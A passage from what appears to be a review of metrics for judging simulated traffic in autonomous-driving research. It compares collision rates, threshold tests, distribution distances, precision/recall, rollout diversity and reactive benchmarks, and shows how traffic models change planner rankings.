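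That factor overstates the difference. The paper describes the two WOSAC entries' rates as shares of scenarios, but its own rates are shares of agents. If a scene has ten agents and each has a 0.44% chance of colliding, 4.3% of scenes would contain a collision, which is close to the 5–6% of the WOSAC entries. The self-play agents also had an easier task. Each one knew where its recorded counterpart ended up and disappeared on arrival, and the simulation had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. Many agents started beside their goals and only had to stay there. Excluding those agents raises the collision rate to 0.5% and the off-road rate to 0.6%.

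Unlike a likelihood, an event rate can be compared with crash statistics from real roads, which don't depend on the errors in Waymo's tracks. At 0.44% per nine-second scene, an agent collides about once every 34 minutes, or every 20 kilometres at an average speed of 36 km/h. The paper cites one crash per 24,800 kilometres for human drivers in San Francisco, so the agents collide roughly 1,200 times as often. Some simulated contacts would be too slight for anyone to report, but that can't explain a gap this large.

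Event rates also show where an agent fails. Roundabouts made up 15% of the scenes with the highest collision rates. When the researchers moved the goals of 27 agents behind them, the collision rate rose from zero to 10%. A low rate therefore applies only to situations like those tested.

Even in those situations, a low collision rate doesn't show that the driving is realistic. Stationary traffic rarely crashes, and a driver who forces everyone else to brake can also avoid collisions. The self-play reward didn't include courtesy, comfort or normal speeds. The scores of later self-play agents showed that a model that imitates human drivers can crash more often and still be more realistic.

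### Pass or fail

The nuPlan benchmark uses similar measurements to judge the tested vehicle instead of the traffic around it. Hagedorn and colleagues describe its closed-loop score as a weighted combination of progress along the route, comfort and whether time-to-collision stays within bounds. If the vehicle causes a collision or leaves the drivable area, the score for that scenario is zero. NAVSIM, a related benchmark for driving software, also combines graded measures with tests that can reduce the whole score to zero.

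These tests measure how well an agent drives, and a high score doesn't mean it drives like a human. When the surrounding traffic replays its recorded movements, the recorded human path scores 94 out of 100 and PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that follows the lane centre, scores 93. But on nuPlan's separate measure of similarity to the human driver, PDM-Closed scores 42, while the human path scores 100 by definition.

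Thresholds can also reveal faults in simulated traffic that a likelihood does not show. In ReactSim-Bench, Zhang and colleagues count how often a simulated vehicle's acceleration exceeds 6 m/s² and how often the curvature of its path exceeds 0.3 per metre (a turning radius under 3.3 metres). The table compares these rates with the models' kinematic likelihoods.

| Traffic | Acceleration over the limit | Turn too tight | Kinematic likelihood |
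|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives | 0.16% | 2.51% | – |
| VBD | 0.01% | 0.18% | 0.2975 |
| SMART | 9.74% | 4.83% | 0.3510 |
| TrajTok | 3.23% | 3.93% | 0.3652 |

SMART has a higher likelihood than VBD, but its vehicles break the acceleration limit about 60 times as often as recorded ones. This barely affects the likelihood, which depends on how often the simulated values fall where the recorded ones do. If a tenth of an agent's simulated accelerations are extreme and the rest match the recording perfectly, its acceleration score falls by only a tenth. The comparison isn't exact, because the threshold rates come from runs in which the tested vehicle followed an unfamiliar path and the likelihoods come from ordinary runs. But that alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

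Thresholds also miss some unrealistic motion. The curvature limit flags a car moving at 1 m/s while turning at 30 degrees per second, because its curvature is 0.52 per metre. It misses a car cornering at 15 m/s and 40 degrees per second, which needs more grip than ordinary tyres have, because the curvature is only 0.05. A threshold can also separate nearly identical values. With a limit of 0.5 seconds, a time-to-collision of 0.49 fails and one of 0.51 passes. A pass rate of 100% is not the right target for simulated traffic either. VBD's vehicles make too-tight turns less often than the recorded ones, which could mean that they drive too smoothly or that the recordings contain heading errors.

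### Comparing traffic in bulk

Some researchers collect every speed in the simulation and every speed in the recordings, and measure the distance between the two distributions. The Wasserstein distance is the average amount by which the simulated values would have to shift to match the recorded ones. For a single measurement it is

$$W=\int |F_{\text{sim}}(x)-F_{\text{rec}}(x)|\,dx,$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of values below $x$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how little two distributions overlap, from 0 when they are identical to ln 2 ≈ 0.69 when they have nothing in common.

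The Wasserstein distance increases with the size of an error, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence may not. If all recorded cars drive at 10 m/s, the Wasserstein distance is 1 m/s for a simulator whose cars all drive at 11 m/s and 5 m/s for one whose cars all drive at 15 m/s. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.69 for both if the histogram bins are narrow enough to separate the speeds.

Montali and colleagues found that two kinds of dataset-wide comparison, the Wasserstein distances in *BITS* (2022) and the Jensen–Shannon distances in Symphony, were too insensitive for the Waymo benchmark. They don't publish their experiments, but an example shows the weakness. If real cars drive at 8 m/s past a school and at 14 m/s on a main road, with equal traffic on both, a simulator that swaps the two speeds has exactly the recorded distribution, so both distances are zero. Waymo's score compares each agent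 with its own recording, so it would penalise every car.

Bulk comparison doesn't need a recorded counterpart for each simulated agent, so it also suits simulations that run longer than any recording.

The Wasserstein distance can also compare individual trajectories. Fauth built a histogram of each measurement for each trajectory and summed the Wasserstein distances between the simulated and recorded histograms, using Waymo's weights. In a test with 100 scenes per agent, this total had a correlation of −0.86 with the realism score, while three simpler distances had correlations between −0.52 and −0.60. Some agreement was inevitable, since the distance uses the same measurements and weights as the score. Its practical advantage is that a value just over a bin edge adds little to the distance, whereas the likelihood is the same for an empty neighbouring bin as for an empty bin at the far end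 of the range.

### Separating plausibility from variety

A single score can't distinguish a simulator whose drivers behave implausibly from one whose drivers all behave alike. Researchers who evaluate image generators separate these problems with two measures, which Fauth applied to traffic. Precision is the share of generated examples that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real examples that resemble a generated one.

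Each trajectory becomes a list of numbers, the minimum and maximum of each of Waymo's ten measurements, so similar trajectories lie close together. Fauth's preferred version gives a simulated trajectory $s$ a probability of being plausible:

$$P(s)=1-\prod_{r}\Big(1-\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{d(s,r)}{R}\Big)\Big),$$

where $r$ runs over the real trajectories, $d$ is the distance, and $R$ is 1.2 times the average distance from a real trajectory to its fourth-nearest neighbour. If $R$ is 2 and only two real trajectories are within range, at distances of 1 and 1.5, the probability is 1 − 0.5 × 0.75 ≈ 0.63. Precision is the average over all simulated trajectories, and recall swaps the roles of real and simulated. Conditional recall compares each recorded trajectory only with simulations of the same road user.

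Fauth tested seven agents on 200 scenes, with about five trajectories per scene.

| Agent | Realism score | Precision | Recall | Conditional recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.371 | 0.162 | 0.108 | 0.043 |
| Constant velocity, half speed | 0.466 | 0.286 | 0.088 | 0.049 |
| IDM on the recorded path | 0.632 | 0.207 | 0.335 | 0.098 |
| The same, more aggressive | 0.551 | 0.157 | 0.337 | 0.077 |
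| IDM along lane centres | 0.669 | 0.443 | 0.423 | 0.157 |
| SMART | 0.706 | 0.713 | 0.689 | 0.503 |
| SMART, training stopped early | 0.683 | 0.677 | 0.706 | 0.504 |

Halving the speed of the constant-velocity agent raises its realism score by 0.095. Precision and recall help explain the gain. The slower cars crash and leave the road less often, which makes them more plausible, but they still only drive straight ahead, so they cover no more of real driving than before.

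Fauth compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Precision and recall each have a τ of 0.714 with the realism score, and conditional recall has 0.905. Seven agents make 21 pairs, so precision and recall each disagree with the score on three pairs, and conditional recall disagrees on one, the two SMART versions, whose values differ by 0.002.

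High agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the seven agents are so different that most sensible measures would rank them similarly. Fauth acknowledges that a benchmark needs to separate close competitors, which this test hardly checks. Agreement with the realism score also can't show that either measure is right, because both use the same ten measurements and so share the same recording errors. For example, a simulated crash can count as plausible because it resembles a false collision in the recordings.

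Using fewer test scenes also usually raises the values, by up to about 0.1, because the remaining real trajectories are further apart and so the range that counts as "close" grows. The two SMART versions differ by less than 0.04 in precision and less than 0.02 in recall, so the apparent loss of variety and gain in plausibility during training may be noise. When Fauth applied the measures to whole generated scenes, τ ranged from 0.2 to 0.73. Fauth also cites a 2025 review that found no measure of this family that passes every basic sanity check.

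### How different are the futures?

Recall still requires recorded trajectories, but a researcher can measure variety without them by comparing a simulator's rollouts with one another. *BITS* runs a scene several times, represents where the agents went in each run as a density profile, and averages the Wasserstein distances between all pairs of profiles.

Hwang, Om and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-ERD*, compare positions directly. The distance between two rollouts $\tau$ and $\tau'$ is

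$$d(\tau,\tau')=\sqrt{\sum_{c}\frac{1}{\sigma_c^2}\,\frac{1}{N_cT}\sum_{i,t}\lVert p_t^i-p_t'^{\,i}\rVert^2},$$

where $c$ is the type of road user, $N_c$ the number of agents of that type, $T$ the number of steps and $p_t^i$ an agent's position. The scale $\sigma_c$ stops fast vehicles from drowning out pedestrians. Cross-Pair Diversity (CPD) is the average of this distance over all pairs of rollouts, 496 pairs for 32 rollouts, and over all scenes.

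CPD does not distinguish variety from error. Suppose a car reaches a fork whose branches are 20 metres apart, and $\sigma_c$ is 10 metres. If 16 rollouts go left and 16 go right, 256 of the 496 pairs have a distance of 2 and the rest have a distance of zero, so CPD is 1.03. If the 16 that went right instead drive into a field 20 metres from the left branch, CPD is still 1.03.

Hwang and colleagues found a real case of this when they compared models on 4% of Waymo's validation scenes.

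| Model | Realism score | CPD |
|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.7807 | 0.1655 |
| CAT-K (fine-tuned SMART) | 0.7842 | 0.1491 |
| DecompGAIL (fine-tuned SMART) | 0.7854 | 0.1420 |
| Flow-ERD before fine-tuning | 0.7836 | 0.1858 |
| The same design, but vehicles can slide sideways | 0.7823 | 0.2046 |
| Flow-ERD | 0.7876 | 0.1684 |
| Flow-ERD, trained with a bonus for variety | 0.7869 | 0.1828 |

The model whose vehicles can slide sideways has the highest CPD, and the researchers attribute much of its extra spread to that impossible motion. They therefore added a stricter version of CPD, which sets a vehicle's contribution to zero if it collides or crosses between road and off-road during the rollout. Strengthening the bonus for variety raised CPD by 0.0202 and stricter CPD by 0.0189, so most of the extra spread came from vehicles that neither collided nor crossed the road boundary. However, the stricter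 version doesn't test for sliding, and it discards cars that enter a car park from the road.

Both fine-tuned versions of SMART in the table gained realism but lost spread, and the loss shows up in CPD but not in the leaderboard's realism score. Flow-ERD scored 0.7878 on the test set, ahead of DecompGAIL (0.7864) and SMART-R1 (0.7858). For that submission, Hwang and colleagues used the version without the variety bonus, because the leaderboard doesn't reward diversity.

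The main difficulty with CPD is that its correct value is unknown. Each recorded scene has only one future, so CPD can't be computed for real traffic, and by the statistical definition of realism too much variety is as wrong as too little. Hwang and colleagues therefore compare the CPD of models with similar realism scores. This is sensible, but it makes CPD a supplement to the realism score and not an independent check on it.

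### Traffic that has to react

Unlike these measures, ReactSim-Bench tests whether simulated drivers respond when the tested vehicle takes a new path. An existing planner proposed 16 paths for each scene. Rules then removed those that stayed too close to the recording, left the drivable area or caused no conflict, and people checked the rest. The tested vehicle changes its timing in 937 of the final 2,636 scenes, its lateral position in 900 and its direction in 799.

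The main result is the average number of simulated vehicles per scene that collide with the tested vehicle and are at fault. A simulated vehicle is at fault if its front hits the tested vehicle, if the tested vehicle was standing still, or if the simulated vehicle had already left the road. Simulated vehicles that have stopped or are hit from behind are not at fault. A second measure counts simulated vehicles whose time-to-collision with the tested vehicle falls below 0.5 seconds at any step.

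| Traffic | At-fault collisions per scene | Vehicles under 0.5 s per scene |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed recordings | 0.9829 | 1.5380 |
| CTG | 0.6195 | 0.9476 |
| VBD | 0.2276 | 0.4711 |
| MTR | 0.1457 | 0.5819 |
| CAT-K | 0.1426 | 0.4029 |
| SMART | 0.1419 | 0.3976 |
| TrajTok | 0.1407 | 0.4173 |

All the learned models react to some extent, and SMART has 86% fewer of these collisions than replayed traffic. The time-to-collision count adds information because MTR collides about as rarely as SMART but gets dangerously close much more often.

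Zhang and colleagues point out that CAT-K beats SMART on realism but reacts slightly worse. The two models differ by 0.0007 collisions per scene, or about two collisions in the whole benchmark. Even CAT-K and TrajTok differ by only about five, so all three models are effectively tied on collisions. The contrast between these three and CTG or VBD is much better evidence.

The researchers also varied how often the models replan. Replanning more than once a second generally improved the models' reactions, because they received the tested vehicle's actual movements sooner, although the best rate differed between models. In the WOSAC test of Wayformer, frequent replanning lowered the score, and a model that controls every road agent gains little from replanning.

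The tests have no human baseline. Zhang and colleagues checked that reasonable drivers could avoid the conflicts, but not how real drivers would respond, so the benchmark always scores fewer collisions as better. Traffic that braked gently to a halt and stayed there would do very well, because the fault rule excuses stopped vehicles and none of the other measures penalises excessive caution. The tested vehicle's path is also fixed in advance, so it never yields to the surrounding traffic. The time-to-collision count, like Waymo's, covers only a vehicle that is ahead and roughly in line.

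### What happens to the verdict on driving software

Developers use simulated traffic to judge driving software, so changing the traffic may change which software scores best. Hagedorn and colleagues tested this by replacing nuPlan's IDM vehicles with SMART agents and rerunning 14 planners, including the recorded human path. The table gives scores for some of them on 1,090 standard scenes and on ten lane changes in dense traffic.

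| Planner | Standard, IDM traffic | Standard, SMART traffic | Dense, IDM traffic | Dense, SMART traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 93 | 90 | 66 | 29 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 93 | 89 | 62 | 46 |
| IDM planner (rules) | 77 | 77 | 63 | 53 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 77 | 72 | 74 | 42 |
| GC-PGP (imitation) | 56 | 50 | 61 | 0 |

Nearly every planner scored lower in SMART traffic than in IDM traffic. In the standard scenes, planners that learned by imitation lost 5.2 points on average and rule-based ones lost 2.0. On 280 harder scenes, the rule-based planners lost more, 4.5 points compared with 2.8. Scores for time-to-collision, progress, comfort and at-fault collisions fell the most, which fits the explanation that IDM vehicles leave large gaps and yield early. Some planners improved in lane changes and turns, because SMART agents, unlike IDM vehicles, react to cars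 in neighbouring lanes.

In the standard scenes, there is little evidence that IDM traffic distorts rankings. Apart from ties, only two pairs changed places. PDM-Open (53) moved above GC-PGP (50), and the IDM planner (77) moved above the recorded human path (76). The order changed a lot in dense lane changes, where PlanTF fell from first to fourth and the simple IDM planner rose to first. But with only ten scenes, each can shift the average by up to ten points, so a different selection could easily change this ranking again.

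The drop in scores doesn't show which traffic is closer to reality. Hagedorn and colleagues judge that mainly by the realism score, 0.76 for SMART and 0.62 for IDM, and by SMART's smaller displacement error. Some of the lost points may also come from SMART's own mistakes, given its at-fault collisions in ReactSim-Bench. Hagedorn and colleagues also made SMART always choose its most probable movement so that runs would be repeatable. This removes drivers who behave in unlikely ways, and they are often the ones worth testing against.

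### Would people agree?

Another way to check a realism score is to show people recorded and simulated traffic and see whether the score matches their judgements. Fauth's survey of evaluation methods describes such comparisons for text, images, video and audio, but cites none for traffic. Results from those other fields are a reason for caution. BLEU and ROUGE, two standard measures of machine-written text, remain popular even though they agree poorly with human judgement, and a study of image generators found that no existing measure matched people's sense of realism.

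The closest equivalent in Fauth's own work is a tool that shows a trajectory beside its nearest neighbours, so that a researcher can see whether trajectories with similar numbers also look similar. In this check, the Wasserstein distance gave the most sensible neighbours. For whole generated scenes, precision and recall often did not match how the scenes looked. These are one researcher's impressions, and no panel of viewers or blind comparison was used to test them.

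A proper study would be cheap to run, since the recordings are public and a scene lasts nine seconds. I expect viewers would spot a car that stops for no reason or a pedestrian walking through a van, errors that the realism score can fail to penalize or even reward. They would probably struggle to notice that 2% of drivers brake too hard when the true figure is 1%, and statistical measures are better for detecting that kind of error.
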